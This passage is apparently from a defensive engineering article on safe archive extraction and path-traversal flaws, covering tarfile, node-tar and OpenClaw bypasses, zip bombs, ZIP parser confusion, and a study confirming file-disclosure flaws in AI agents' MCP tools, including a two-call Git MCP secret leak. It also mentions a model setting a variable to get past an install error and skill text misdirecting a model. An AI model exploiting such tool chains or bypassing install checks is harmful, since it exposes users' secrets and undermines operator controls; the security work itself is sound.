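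Changing the default would break programs that relied on the old behaviour, so Python 3.12 and 3.13 only show a warning if the caller doesn't choose a filter, and still extract everything. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, uses `data` by default, 18 years after the original report. An agent that may run on an older version should pass `filter="data"`. If that version lacks filters, the call fails instead of unpacking without protection.

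PEP 706 left `zipfile` alone because its defaults were already similar to the `data` filter.

### Seven filter bypasses in 15 months

The filter works only if it correctly predicts where an entry will go. Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*, announced on 3 June 2025, describes four ways to bypass it. The most serious, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files outside the destination even with the `data` filter. Caleb Brown of Google reported it, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-4517*. CVE-2025-4330 and CVE-2025-4138 allowed links that pointed outside the destination, and CVE-2024-12718 allowed changes to the metadata of files outside it, such as their modification times.

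The filter assumed that Python's `realpath` would resolve a path to the same place as the operating system would. By default, `realpath` ignores errors and returns a path even if it could not resolve all of it, so the filter could approve an incompletely resolved path that led elsewhere. In *Normalize link targets in tarfile, add os.path.realpath(strict='allow_missing')*, Langa, Viktorin and colleagues added a mode that tolerates a missing file but reports other errors. Anthropic's Filesystem server had needed the same distinction in its error branch.

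The fix also simplifies link targets before checking them, so that `a/../b` becomes `b`. Without this step, a later archive entry could redirect the link by changing where `a` leads, because the system resolves the target again each time the link is used. According to the documentation, simplifying the target may change where a legitimate link points if `a` is itself a symbolic link.

The fifth flaw in the announcement, CVE-2025-4435, made `tarfile` extract entries that a filter had refused, under an error setting that was supposed to make it skip them.

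Python's security team first suggested a workaround that rejected links with `..` in their targets, but the sample code checked only hard links, not symbolic links. It also split each target into just two parts, so it missed a `..` in the middle. A correction followed within half an hour. The corrected code, which sethmlarson posted on GitHub, checks every component of every link's target.

Three more bypasses appeared in the summer of 2026. The first, CVE-2026-7774, used links with empty or directory-like names to redirect later entries outside the destination, according to Python's *Security-announce* (2026).

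The second, CVE-2026-11940, resulted from an incomplete fix for one of the 2025 flaws. Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-11940] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory*, explains that a hard link in an archive can refer to a symbolic link. If `tarfile` had to recreate the symbolic link at the hard link's location, it still checked the target relative to the symbolic link's original location. For example, a link in `plugin/docs` with the target `../shared` safely leads to `plugin/shared`, but the same link in `plugin` leads to `/work/app/shared`, outside the destination directory. Mondoo lists 3.13.15 and 3.14.7 among the fixed versions.

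The third involved names that leave the destination and come back, such as `../other/../plugin/readme.txt`. Coopersmith (2026), in *[CVE-2026-19672] CPython*, forwarded the announcement in August. The filter correctly resolved the file's path to a location inside the destination, but `tarfile` created the intermediate directories from the original name, including `other` outside the destination. The result was only an empty directory. The name also had to include the destination's name, so unpacking into a randomly named directory prevented the attack.

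The filter is still worth using because, without it, an archive can write outside the destination using the methods from 2007. But seven bypasses between June 2025 and August 2026 are a good reason to unpack untrusted archives inside a sandbox as well.

### Link targets in node-tar

node-tar had a similar series of flaws in early 2026, most of them in its handling of links. By default the library confines entries to the extraction directory, but up to version 7.5.2 it didn't check where links led. According to OSV's *GHSA-8qq5-rm4j-mr97* (2026), it joined a hard link's target to the extraction directory using a function that discards the directory if the target is absolute. It passed symbolic-link targets to the system unchanged. Version 7.5.3 fixed both problems in January.

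CVE-2026-24842 followed later that month. The code in Docker's *CVE-2026-24842* shows that the security check resolved a hard link's target from the link's own directory, which is the rule for symbolic links. The code that created the link resolved the target from the extraction directory, as the TAR format requires. For a hard link in `docs` with the target `../key.txt`, the check would produce `plugin/key.txt`, but the link would lead to `/work/app/key.txt`. OSV's *CVE-2026-24842* (2026) lists 7.5.7 as the first safe version. The most reliable fix for this kind of mismatch is to calculate the path once and use the result for both the check and the link.

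A link's target can also look safe as text but lead outside the directory through other links. In February, OSV's *GHSA-83g3-92jg-28cx* (2026) described a hard link that escaped through a chain of symbolic links. An attacker could use it to read and write files outside the directory with the user's permissions, and node-tar 7.5.8 fixed it, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-26960*. Two more flaws came from the same mistake in handling Windows targets that began with a drive letter but no slash. releasealert.dev's *isaacs/node-tar CVE History* lists the fix for hard links in 7.5.10 and the one for symbolic links in 7.5.11.

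node-tar reserves paths so that entries it extracts at the same time don't interfere with each other. Up to version 7.5.3, it didn't recognise that macOS treats some names as the same, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-23950* (2026). Entries in a single archive could therefore race with each other, without any outside process.

npm itself escaped the January link-target flaw because it drops all hard and symbolic links when it unpacks a package. For users who couldn't upgrade, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-23950* (2026) recommends dropping symbolic links to prevent the name-collision attack too. This is much easier to get right than checking each target, and an agent's plugin installer can usually do the same. A few packages that rely on links will then fail to work.

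Later flaws include another escape through nested symbolic links and `..`. ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for tar in npm* attributes it to a check that examined only the text of the link target.

### OpenClaw's install commands

OpenClaw's commands for installing skills, hooks and plugins and for setting up the Signal messaging service unpack archives from a local file or a web address. PT Security's *PT-2026-23560* (2026) describes a flaw in all four commands that let a crafted archive write outside the extraction directory. It affected versions 2026.1.16-2 to 2026.2.13. OSV's *GHSA-p25h-9q54-ffvw* (2026) attributes the problem in TAR files to insufficient checks on entry names. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw in February 2026, nearly eight years after Snyk's disclosure.

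An attacker had to get someone to install an untrusted archive. If the user was going to run the plugin's code with full permissions anyway, the flaw gave the attacker little additional access. Python's announcement makes the same point about source packages, which can run any code while they build. But Zip Slip happens during unpacking, before anyone can review the files, and a sandbox that applies only when the skill runs doesn't prevent it.

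Version 2026.2.14 did not make every kind of extraction safe. The ZIP code still checked output paths only as text, so a symbolic link already in the destination could redirect a write. An earlier archive or a cloned repository could have left such a link there. According to Miggo's *GHSA-jxrq-8fm4-9p58*, the repair planned for version 2026.2.22 did the following:

- refused symbolic links anywhere in the destination path
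- checked that the resolved path was inside the extraction directory
- opened output files without following links, where the system supported it
- added a test with a link planted in advance

Another OpenClaw installer bypassed this shared code for skills packed as `.tar.bz2` files and ran the system's `tar` command instead, according to OSV's *GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227* (2026). That route lacked the shared extractor's size limits and its block on special entries, so a crafted archive could disrupt the user's machine. Sending every format through one extractor would avoid such gaps.

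Checking entry names isn't enough if the archive's author can also choose the target directory. Before version 2026.2.1, OpenClaw named a plugin's directory after the `name` field in its `package.json`. Averlon's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* explains that if the last part of that name was `..`, the installer used the parent of the extensions directory. Even entries with harmless names could then land in the wrong place. Python's package installer, pip, had a related flaw, which its developers disclosed in June 2026. Pip treated the names of a package's commands as paths, so it could install them outside the intended directory.

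## A safe extraction procedure

An agent can avoid most of these flaws by refusing links in archives. It can limit the damage from the rest by unpacking into a new directory and moving that directory into place only after every check has passed.

Suppose the agent is installing a plugin at `/work/app/plugin`, and nothing exists there yet:

1. Copy the archive to a private location, and stop if it exceeds a size limit. Working from a copy prevents another process from changing the archive between the checks and the extraction.
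2. List the entries with the same library that will unpack them. Refuse the archive if it has too many entries, if any entry is a link, device or named pipe, or if any name is absolute, contains a `..` component or appears twice. This rejects most bad archives before the tool has written any of their files.
3. Create a directory with a random name next to the target, accessible only to the user, and open a root handle to it. The new directory contains no old links for an entry to follow.
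4. Create each file through the root handle, in a mode that fails if the name exists. If the earlier check missed something, the write still can't leave the directory or replace another entry's file. This also catches colliding names such as `Docs` and `docs`.
5. Count the bytes that come out of the decompressor, and stop before writing any that would exceed the limit for the entry or for the whole archive.
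6. Ignore the stored owner and set safe permissions, because the archive's author chose the stored ones.
7. Check that the files on disk match the list, and run any malware scan on them.
8. Flush the files, then rename the directory to `plugin` in a step that fails if the name is taken. Other programs see either no plugin or all of it.
9. If any step fails, delete the private directory and the copy, and report which entry broke which rule.

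Many installers drop the first component of every name, so that `package/start.js` becomes `start.js`. The tool has to check the shortened name too, because dropping `package/` from `package//etc/hosts` could leave the absolute path `/etc/hosts`.

The documentation for safe_unzip, a Rust library, estimates that checking the entries in a separate pass first makes extraction twice as slow. Without that pass, a failure leaves the earlier files on disk. A disk error can still leave a partial result even with the pass, so the documentation recommends extracting into a temporary directory and then moving the result. A tool that already uses a private directory can check each entry as it unpacks it, because it deletes everything after a failure anyway.

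For a compressed TAR file, the tool has to decompress the whole archive to list the names, so the limits on output and time must also apply during the listing.

### Decompression bombs

A decompression bomb is a small archive that expands into an enormous amount of data. DEFLATE, the usual compression method in ZIP files, can shrink data by a factor of at most 1,032. Older bombs got past this limit by nesting archives. The best known, 42.zip, is 42 kB and expands to 4.5 petabytes if a program unpacks all six layers. Most programs unpack only the outer layer, which produces 0.6 MB.

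*A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) describes how to exceed the limit without nesting archives. The list at the end of a ZIP file records where each file's data starts, and the format doesn't prevent files' data from overlapping, so one block of highly compressed data can serve as the content of many files. Each extra file adds fewer than 100 bytes to the archive but a full copy of the block to the output. A larger archive has room for both a larger block and more files, so the output grows with the square of the archive's size.

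| Archive | Size | Output | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| zbsm.zip | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 129,000 times |
| zblg.zip | 9.9 MB | 281 TB | 28 million times |
| zbxl.zip, which needs 64-bit extensions | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 98 million times |

A tool must count the bytes as it writes them, because whoever made the archive also wrote its declared sizes, and Fifield warns that these may not match the actual output. The tool can still add up the declared sizes before extracting and refuse the archive if the total is too large.

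Checking for overlapping files detects bombs of this kind, and Python added such a check when it fixed CVE-2024-0450. Other bombs don't use overlaps, so Fifield recommends running the parser in a sandbox that limits its time, memory and disk space.

Declared sizes are more reliable in TAR files than in ZIP files, because the extractor uses a TAR entry's size to find where the next entry starts. OpenClaw's extractor counts the real bytes of ZIP entries but uses the declared sizes in the headers for TAR entries. This works as long as the code that enforces the limit and the code that writes the file use the same size.

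Scanning an archive before unpacking it carries the same risk. In *clamav*, Böck (2019) reported that Fifield's example files caused extreme processor load and very long scans in ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. If ClamAV was running as a background service, interrupting the scan didn't stop the load.

In *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, a white paper on archive security in Python, Larson (2025) considers archive bombs a minor concern for installers. At worst, the installation fails or the machine is unusable until someone restores it. An outage is more serious for a package repository because it affects all its users. An agent is closer to an installer, but it often runs unattended, and a full disk also stops it from saving its own state. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28452* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had no strict limits before version 2026.2.14 and gives the flaw a medium severity score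 of 5.5.

### What fs-safe's limits permit

OpenClaw's documented example for `extractArchive`, the extraction function in fs-safe, sets five limits:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Archive size | 256 MiB |
| Number of entries | 50,000 |
| Output from one entry | 256 MiB |
| Total output | 512 MiB |
| Time | 15 seconds |

These values allow two entries of the maximum size, or 50,000 entries averaging about 10.5 KiB. Writing the full 512 MiB within 15 seconds requires about 34 MiB per second, so a large but harmless archive may time out on a slow network drive.

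The limit on archive size does little against decompression bombs. At DEFLATE's maximum compression, an archive of about half a megabyte can expand to 512 MiB. Without an output limit, a 256 MiB archive could expand to 258 GiB, even with no overlapping files. The archive limit is still useful for libraries that load the whole archive into memory.

Each of the other limits stops something that the rest would miss or notice later:

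| Archive | Limit that stops it |
|---|---|
| zbsm.zip, with 250 files of about 21.8 MB each | Total output, during the 25th file |
| zblg.zip, with 65,534 files of up to 4.3 GB each | Number of entries, before any writing |
| 60,000 empty files | Number of entries |
| One file of 300 MiB | Output from one entry |
| A malformed TAR file that sends the extractor into an endless loop | Time |

A per-entry limit alone would not stop the first archive, because each of its files is less than a tenth of the permitted size. Empty files add nothing to the output total, but each one uses a record on the disk and slows later searches. The per-entry limit matters most if a program will load a whole file into memory.

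The endless loop was a real flaw in Python's `tarfile` (CVE-2025-8194). Larson explains that a negative offset could send the module back to a part of the archive it had already read. A time limit helps only if it stops the extraction itself. In JavaScript, a function can stop waiting for a result while the extraction continues in the background. If the extraction runs in a separate process, the agent can kill that process when the time limit expires.

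The limits apply to a single call. If a model unpacks a nested archive such as 42.zip one layer at a time, each call starts with a new 512 MiB limit. An agent should therefore also keep a running total for the whole task.

Some tools also limit the expansion ratio. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, refuses archives that expand to more than 50 times their compressed size. Larson says PyPI chose this value to let packages with a lot of data through. The Rust library exarch-core has a default ratio limit of 100, with limits of 50 MB per file and 10 GB in total. A ratio limit catches Fifield's bombs early, but it can also refuse a harmless file with very repetitive contents. A limit on total output is still necessary, because a 256 MiB archive that expands to 50 times its size produces 12.5 GiB.

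### Two lists in one ZIP file

A ZIP file describes its contents in two places. A local header with the name and sizes comes just before each file's data, and a list called the central directory repeats this information near the end of the archive:

```
local header: plugin.json     data
local header: start.js        data
local header: extra.js        data
central directory: plugin.json, start.js
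end record: position of the central directory
```

A scanner that reads the central directory finds two files here, but an extractor that reads the local headers finds three and may unpack `extra.js` unscanned.

uv, a Python package installer made by the company Astral, had this problem up to version 0.8.5. It unpacked packages while they were still downloading, so it relied on the local headers. Astral's *uv security advisory* describes two ways in which its results could differ from those of pip. uv could extract files that were missing from the central directory. It also interpreted the position in the end record differently from Python's `zipfile`, because the ZIP specification doesn't make clear where to count from. An archive with two central directories could therefore give each program a different set of files.

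Comparing the archive's hash with a trusted value does not reveal the difference, because both programs read exactly the same bytes.

Version 0.8.6 made uv stricter:

- It compares the local headers with the central directory and refuses an archive in which either one lists something the other doesn't.
- It reads to the end of the archive and refuses any data after the end record.
- It refuses files whose sizes or checksums don't match their data.
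- It refuses an archive comment that appears to contain ZIP control records.

Users can restore the old behaviour with an environment variable. An agent's operator should prevent the model from setting this variable to get past an installation error.

According to PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025), PyPI also rejects uploads with duplicate names, mismatched lists or trailing data, so that these archives never reach an installer. It found no evidence that anyone had used PyPI to exploit the flaw. Of its 15,000 most downloaded projects, 13,468 published packages in the ZIP-based wheel format, and only eight of those had problems. This suggests an agent can be equally strict without refusing many real packages. PyPI's checks don't cover private package indexes.

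After the fix, uv and Python's `zipfile` still disagreed about names that contain a null byte. According to a further uv advisory listed by GitLab, `zipfile` cut the name off at that byte and extracted the file, while uv skipped it.

TAR files can be ambiguous too, because an entry may have one size in its original header and another in an extension header, which takes precedence. OSV's *CVE-2025-62518* (2025) describes how astral-tokio-tar, a Rust library, used the original size, often zero, to find the next entry, so it read the file's contents as more archive entries. Another program would see one ordinary file where this library unpacked several. Version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw in October 2025. The older tokio-tar has the same flaw and no maintainer, so RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust packages, recommends switching to another library.

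Scanning the unpacked files in the private directory avoids the problem, because the scanner reads what the extractor wrote. This only works if nothing runs or loads the files before the scan finishes. Strict format checks also help. Larson mentions a test of many ZIP programs in which ronomon/zip had the fewest disagreements. It rejects ambiguous archives by design, including some harmless ones.

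### Refusing links or keeping the safe ones

Refusing every link is the simplest rule, and it can work even in an ecosystem as large as npm. But some archives need links. Linux software often uses them to give one shared library several version names, and macOS applications use them inside their frameworks. Source code archives may contain them too. Larson notes that real archives also use `..` in link targets, so rejecting those targets would break some harmless packages.

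Allowing links that stay inside keeps these archives working, but it invites the kind of errors that Python's data filter and node-tar made.

A tool that must support links can reduce the risk by creating them last:

1. Write all the ordinary files and directories, so that no file passes through a link from the archive.
2. Create the symbolic links, refusing absolute targets and names that already exist.
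3. Resolve every link on disk, and reject the archive if any of them leads outside.
4. For each hard link, copy the file it refers to and count the copied bytes towards the limits.

This is safe only if the tool then moves the whole directory into place under a new name. Suppose an archive contains a link to `../shared`, which is an ordinary directory in the private copy. If the tool merges the files into an existing directory where `shared` is a link to another location, the new link also leads to that location.

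safezip's *Project source-tree* documents a Python library that can reject links, ignore them or extract them as ordinary files. In a ZIP file, a symbolic link's data is its target path, so extracting a link as an ordinary file produces a small text file containing that path. Ignoring links or turning them into text lets the installation finish, but the program may fail later for no obvious reason. An error that names the link is more useful to the model and the user.

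### Permissions and verification

Most plugins need only the executable permission from the archive. The Go package *archive* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) keeps only the owner's executable permission. A tool should at least remove the setuid and setgid bits, which make a program run with the privileges of its owner or group. It should also remove write access for other users. The tool should set directory permissions last, because it can't add files to a directory it has already made read-only.

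ZIP files contain a checksum for each file, which detects accidental damage. It doesn't detect tampering, since anyone who changes a file can also update its checksum. To detect tampering, the tool needs a hash or signature that it got separately from a trusted source.

A hash of the unpacked files is better than a hash of the archive if programs may read the archive differently. Go's DirHash scheme hashes each file, then hashes the list of file names and file hashes. Larson points out that DirHash leaves out links and empty directories.

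Python wheels include a file called RECORD, which lists the other files and usually their hashes. The standard requires installers to refuse a package that doesn't match its RECORD, but PyPI found that most installers don't check. PyPI planned to start rejecting mismatched uploads in February 2026. The check catches unlisted files, but it doesn't show that the listed files are safe, because an attacker who makes the whole package can write a matching list.

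### Staging and merging in extractArchive

fs-safe's `extractArchive` also unpacks into a private directory, but then merges the files into the destination instead of renaming the directory. The OpenClaw commit *fix: harden archive extraction destinations* introduced this method for TAR files:

1. Refuse a destination that is itself a symbolic link, and resolve its canonical path.
2. Create a private directory inside the destination and unpack the archive there.
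3. Go through the unpacked files, refusing symbolic links and anything else that isn't an ordinary file or directory.
4. Check each destination path for links, then copy the file there with the same protected functions that OpenClaw uses for direct writes.
5. Apply the file's ordinary permissions, without setuid or setgid.
6. Delete the private directory, whether or not the extraction succeeded.

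The commit's tests put a link in the destination before unpacking, and confirm that extraction fails and no file appears outside.

Merging lets an archive add files to a directory that already contains some. But the commit copies the files one at a time and doesn't undo earlier copies if it fails, which can leave a mixture of old and new files. Because the private copies remain until the end, an archive at the 512 MiB limit can briefly take up 1 GiB.

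The files also pass through a directory that other processes may be changing. GitLab's *GHSA-r54r-wmmq-mh84* (2026) describes a parent-directory race in OpenClaw's ZIP extraction. The TAR commit had a similar gap because it changed permissions by path instead of through a handle.

For a new plugin, renaming the whole directory is simpler and safer than merging. For an update, the tool can swap the old and new directories in one step, then delete the old one. If the user has saved settings inside the plugin's directory, the tool has to copy them to the new directory before the swap. Merging is necessary only when the user wants to add the files to an existing project.

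### Extraction with os.Root and tarfile

Neil gives archive extraction as a typical use for Go's `os.Root`. It confines the writes, but the developer has to write the rest of the extractor. Python's `tarfile` unpacks the archive itself but lacks most of the limits:

| | fs-safe `extractArchive` | Go `os.Root` with an archive library | Python `tarfile` with the `data` filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | ZIP and TAR | Whatever the library reads | TAR |
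| Staying inside | Protected copy from a private directory | Handle-relative lookup for each write | Path check before each entry |
| Links in the archive | Refuses them | The developer decides | Allows those that stay inside |
| Size and count limits | Built in | The developer adds them | None |
| After a failure | Deletes the private directory, but merged files may remain | The developer cleans up | Earlier files remain |

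`os.Root` gives the strongest protection against another process that is changing the directory. `tarfile` looks up each path again after the filter has approved it, so another process can change the directory between the check and the extraction. A Python tool can reduce this risk by unpacking into a new directory that no untrusted process can reach. It can also use its own filter to refuse links and count entries before applying the `data` filter.

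`extractArchive` is the easiest option for a JavaScript agent. To install the files in one step, the agent can use it to unpack the archive into an empty temporary directory and then itself rename that directory.

### Running the unpacked files

Safe extraction controls where the files go and how much space they take, but it does not show that they are harmless to run. OpenClaw leaves signature and content checks to the program that uses fs-safe. A signature can confirm who published a plugin, but the publisher may have made a mistake or lost control of the signing key.

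An archive can also affect an agent even if it contains no program. For example, a skill's written instructions can misdirect the model as soon as it reads them. The installer should not merge files that run automatically, such as Git hooks, into a project without the user's approval. It should also leave a new plugin disabled until the user approves it, and then run its code in a sandbox.

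## How often agents' file tools fail, and how to test one

Most of the flaws described so far were found one program at a time, so they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched public registries of MCP servers for tools that can reach files their stated purpose doesn't require, such as a Git tool that returns the user's SSH key. Their system, MCP-FSD, scans each server's code for suspicious handling of paths, then runs selected tools to see whether an attack works. The scan produced thousands of findings, and the runs confirmed 150 flaws.

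### What the scan found

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Listed in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Open source and able to run locally, so the team tried to start them | 7,222 |
| Started, listed their tools and went through triage | 4,806 |
| Gave scan results | 4,292 |
| Had at least one finding | 2,818 |

The flagged servers make up 66% of those scanned and 13% of the whole catalogue. A finding is only a place in the code that looks wrong, so neither figure is the share of vulnerable servers.

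During triage, a language model sorted the servers by purpose and noted which ones handle files. It marked 787 servers (16.4%) as handling files even though it hadn't classed them as file servers. Huang and colleagues treat this only as a reason to look closer, since a server with another purpose may still need to handle files. For example, a server that gives an agent a memory has to save its data somewhere.

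The scan also uses a language model to trace each tool's path arguments to the file operations that use them. It reported 10,304 findings. In 36.4% of them, the code had no path check. Another 61.6% fell under four rules for flawed checks, which cover bare prefix tests, URL traversal, link races between check and use, and lists of forbidden strings. The URL rule also flags code that can't disclose local files, so this share includes some harmless cases.

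Node.js files accounted for 54.3% of the findings and Python files for 42.6%. Python servers more often had no check, while Node.js servers more often had a faulty one. Huang and colleagues blame the official TypeScript development kit, which has no function for keeping a path inside a directory, so developers write their own. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### 150 flaws confirmed by running the tools

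MCP-FSD chose candidates that take a path-like argument, could return a file's contents and run on the local machine. For each one, a language model worked out which files the tool should need. MCP-FSD then put a file of fake credentials outside that area and a harmless file inside it, and made three runs:

| Run | Request | Sandbox | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack | Off | The response contains the fake credentials |
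| 2 | Ordinary request | On | The request succeeds |
| 3 | Same attack as in run 1 | On | The response doesn't contain them |

The sandbox used macOS's Seatbelt. Run 1 shows that the attack works. Run 2 is needed because a sandbox that broke the server entirely would also pass run 3. If run 3 ends with a permission error, the sandbox evidently blocked the attack. An empty response is weaker evidence, because something else may have gone wrong.

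The 150 confirmed cases passed this test. In 136 of them, the evidence was the exact text of the fake credentials. In the other 14, it was a sign such as a file the tool had written. Each case is a combination of a tool and a sandbox policy, not a server, so dividing 150 by 2,818 would not give a failure rate.

A plain traversal path was enough in 144 of the 150 attacks. The other six needed the path inside a valid document, such as a Word file or a Terraform configuration. Only 38 attacks had to get past an explicit check, although flawed checks made up most of the scan's findings. Missing checks may be easier to exploit automatically than flawed ones.

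Trying a few `..` paths on every tool would therefore have caught most of the confirmed flaws. The three runs vary the request and the sandbox but not the timing, so they are poorly suited to finding race conditions.

### A selective sample and inferred boundaries

About two thirds of the catalogued servers never reached the start-up stage. Among those that did, 86.3% of the Python servers started, but only 11.9% of the Rust servers did. Node.js and Python servers made up 97% of the resulting sample, and one registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The results provide little evidence about remote servers or commercial servers with private code.

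The inferred boundaries are a bigger weakness. The model drafts each one from the tool's description, arguments and launch settings, and MCP-FSD extends it to cover files that the code evidently needs. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often these boundaries are correct. If a boundary is too narrow, MCP-FSD reports a tool designed to read any file as vulnerable, and if it is too wide, MCP-FSD misses a real flaw. Run 2 shows only that the boundary allows one ordinary request.

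A configured directory or an existing path check is better evidence of what the developer intended. Huang and colleagues reported 13 findings to maintainers, and 11 cited such evidence from the code or configuration.

The study also measured few unauthorised writes. Its main test checks the response for file contents, so it can miss a tool that overwrites a file and replies "done". In a separate case, a server called mcp-architect built a storage path from a project ID without checking it, and the researchers made it create a file outside its storage directory. They had to look at the disk to confirm this.

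Every test starts with the tool call, so the tests don't measure how often an attacker's text would cause a real model to make that call.

### git_add: a secret disclosed in two calls

Two of the reported flaws were in Anthropic's Git MCP server, which offers Git operations as separate tools. `git_add` stages a file, which means copying its contents into Git's storage for the next commit. `git_diff_staged` shows what has been staged. With a repository at `/work/app`, the first flaw worked like this:

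| Call | What the server does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `git_add` with `../app_secrets/key.txt` | Reads the key and stores a copy in the repository | Confirmation that the file is staged |
| `git_diff_staged` | Compares the staged copy with the last commit | The text of the key |

A test that checked only the first call's response and the second call's file access would pass both, because the response contains no secret and the second call never opens a file outside the repository. Blocking access to the key after the first call wouldn't help, because Git already has a copy. Shen and colleagues list such chains of individually harmless tools as a threat.

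This flaw is CVE-2026-27735. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), the server staged files through a GitPython library function that didn't keep relative paths inside the repository. Version 2026.1.14 instead passes the paths to Git's command-line program, which rejects any that lead outside the repository. The public record followed about six weeks later, on 25 February, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 6.4.

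MCP-FSD ran both calls on the older version. Without the sandbox, the calls returned the fake credentials. With it, access to an ordinary file worked normally and the attack failed with a permission error.

### git_init: making a private directory into a repository

The server's `git_init` tool had a different flaw, CVE-2025-68143, which let it create a repository in any directory the server process could reach, including `/work/app_secrets`. The other tools would then treat that directory as a normal repository, and two more calls could stage the key and display it. Restricting `git_add` to files inside its repository doesn't prevent this, because the key is now inside the new repository. The server has to check that the location is inside the workspace the operator chose before it creates the repository.

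The developers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) explains that the server is only for existing repositories. MCP-FSD flagged this flaw from the source code but did not test it in the three runs.

Removing `git_init` did not protect repositories that already existed elsewhere on the machine. The `--repository` option was meant to restrict the server to one repository, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) reports that later calls could still specify another. Version 2025.12.18 resolves the permitted and requested paths, following links, and checks that the requested path is inside the permitted repository. That version still had the `git_add` flaw, so operators could not confine the server to one repository until the January release.

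A tool that appears only to read can also write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports a finding by the company Cyata that unsanitised arguments to `git_diff` could overwrite files. Testers should therefore check the disk for changes even after calling tools that appear only to read.

### One faulty snippet across GitHub

Ordinary web software has the same problem. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) searched GitHub for one faulty pattern, a short Node.js file server that appends the requested path to its own directory and returns whatever file is there.

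| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects found by keyword | 40,546 |
| Code samples flagged by static analysis | 8,397 |
| Flagged samples that the system could run | 4,489 |
| Samples that it successfully attacked | 1,756 |
| Projects fixed after a report | 63 |

The automated attacks worked on only 39% of the flagged samples that ran. That percentage doesn't apply to MCP-FSD, which uses a different scanner, but it shows that scanner findings can far outnumber working attacks. Automated runs also miss flaws. When Akhoundali and colleagues manually started 30 popular projects that their system couldn't run, nine were vulnerable.

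They sent full reports to 464 projects, so the 63 repairs represent a 14% repair rate. Some maintainers no longer worked on the code, used it only for testing or mistook the report for spam.

The oldest copy of the code that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010. A commenter called it vulnerable in 2012, and another raised the same concern in 2014, but a developer tested the code and declared it safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think the developer missed the flaw because browsers and the command-line program curl normally remove `..` from an address before sending it, so a tester's attack never reaches the server.

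The chatbots tested had also learned the pattern. When asked for a secure file server, they wrote vulnerable code in 56 of 80 attempts. They included GPT-3.5, so that rate is long out of date, but file-handling code written by a model still needs the same tests as any other.

### Cases for testing a file tool

A test of an agent's file tool can fail in the same way as those browser tests if some layer normalizes the path before it reaches the tool. The test should send the exact string to the tool and confirm that the same attack succeeds against a deliberately unprotected version.

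The test can use a temporary copy of the directories used throughout, with `app` as the root and `app_secrets` beside it. The key file should contain a fake secret that appears nowhere else. After each case, the test searches every response for the secret, then compares the file names, contents and permissions in `app_secrets` with a record made beforehand.

| Case | Expected result | What a failure shows |
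|---|---|---|
| Ordinary read, write and edit in the root | All succeed | The tool or the test set-up is broken |
| `../other/key.txt` | Refused | The path check is missing |
| `../app_secrets/key.txt` | Refused | If the previous case passed, the prefix test probably lacks its separator |
| `today.txt` is a link to the outside key | A read is refused. A write is refused or replaces the link, and the key doesn't change | The tool follows a link in the last component |
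| `notes` is a link to the outside directory | Refused | The tool protects only the last component |
| New file in an ordinary directory | Created | The rule for missing files is too strict |
| New file through a link to an outside name that doesn't exist yet | Nothing appears outside | The tool checks only the link's parent directory |
| Another process replaces `notes` with a link after the check | Nothing outside changes | The tool looks up the path again after checking it |
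| `today.txt` is a hard link to the key | A write leaves the key unchanged. A read is refused if the policy forbids hard links | The tool overwrites files in place or doesn't check for other names |
| The process dies just before the final rename | The old file is complete | The tool writes directly into the target |
| Two processes edit different settings, starting from the same version | Both changes survive, or the second process gets a conflict error | Lost update |
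| Archive with a `..` name, or a link followed by a file that passes through it | Refused, with nothing written outside or left half-installed | The extractor trusts names or links |
| Archive that expands beyond the limit | Extraction stops at the limit and removes its files | The extractor trusts the declared sizes or doesn't clean up |
| One call copies an outside file into the root and another displays it | The first call is refused and the secret never appears | The tool checks responses but not what it stores |

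Each path case needs to run on every operation that the agent offers, including moves and deletions.

A test that expects a refusal should also check the reason for it. If someone forgets to create the key file, reading it fails with "not found", and a test that accepts any error passes without testing the refusal. The fs-safe library makes this check easier because it returns a fixed set of error codes, such as `outside-workspace`, `hardlink` and `too-large`. OpenClaw also separates policy refusals from operational failures such as timeouts.

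The two processes in the editing case must be separate programs, because two tasks inside one program might share a queue that another copy of the agent wouldn't use.

### Forcing a race with a test hook

The directory swap is the hardest case to test, because the gap between checking a path and using it may last only microseconds. One approach is to swap the directory repeatedly in the background and hope to hit the gap. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, a vulnerable tool will still pass a test of 10,000 attempts about 37% of the time.

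A test hook removes the element of luck. It is a point in the tool's code where a test can insert a function of its own:

```
check(path)
hook("after check")          # does nothing in normal use
parent = open_parent(path)
hook("after open")           # does nothing in normal use
write(parent, name, text)
```

The test then goes like this:

1. Create `notes/today.txt` in the root and a file with the same name in the outside directory, each with known text.
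2. Set the first hook to rename `notes` and put a link to the outside directory in its place.
3. Ask the tool to write `notes/today.txt`.
4. Confirm that the hook ran and made the swap.
5. Check that the outside file has not changed.
6. Repeat with the swap at each of the other hooks.

Step 4 catches a test that passes only because the tool stopped before reaching the hook. Step 5 shouldn't also require an error, because a tool that already has the original directory open can safely finish writing there.

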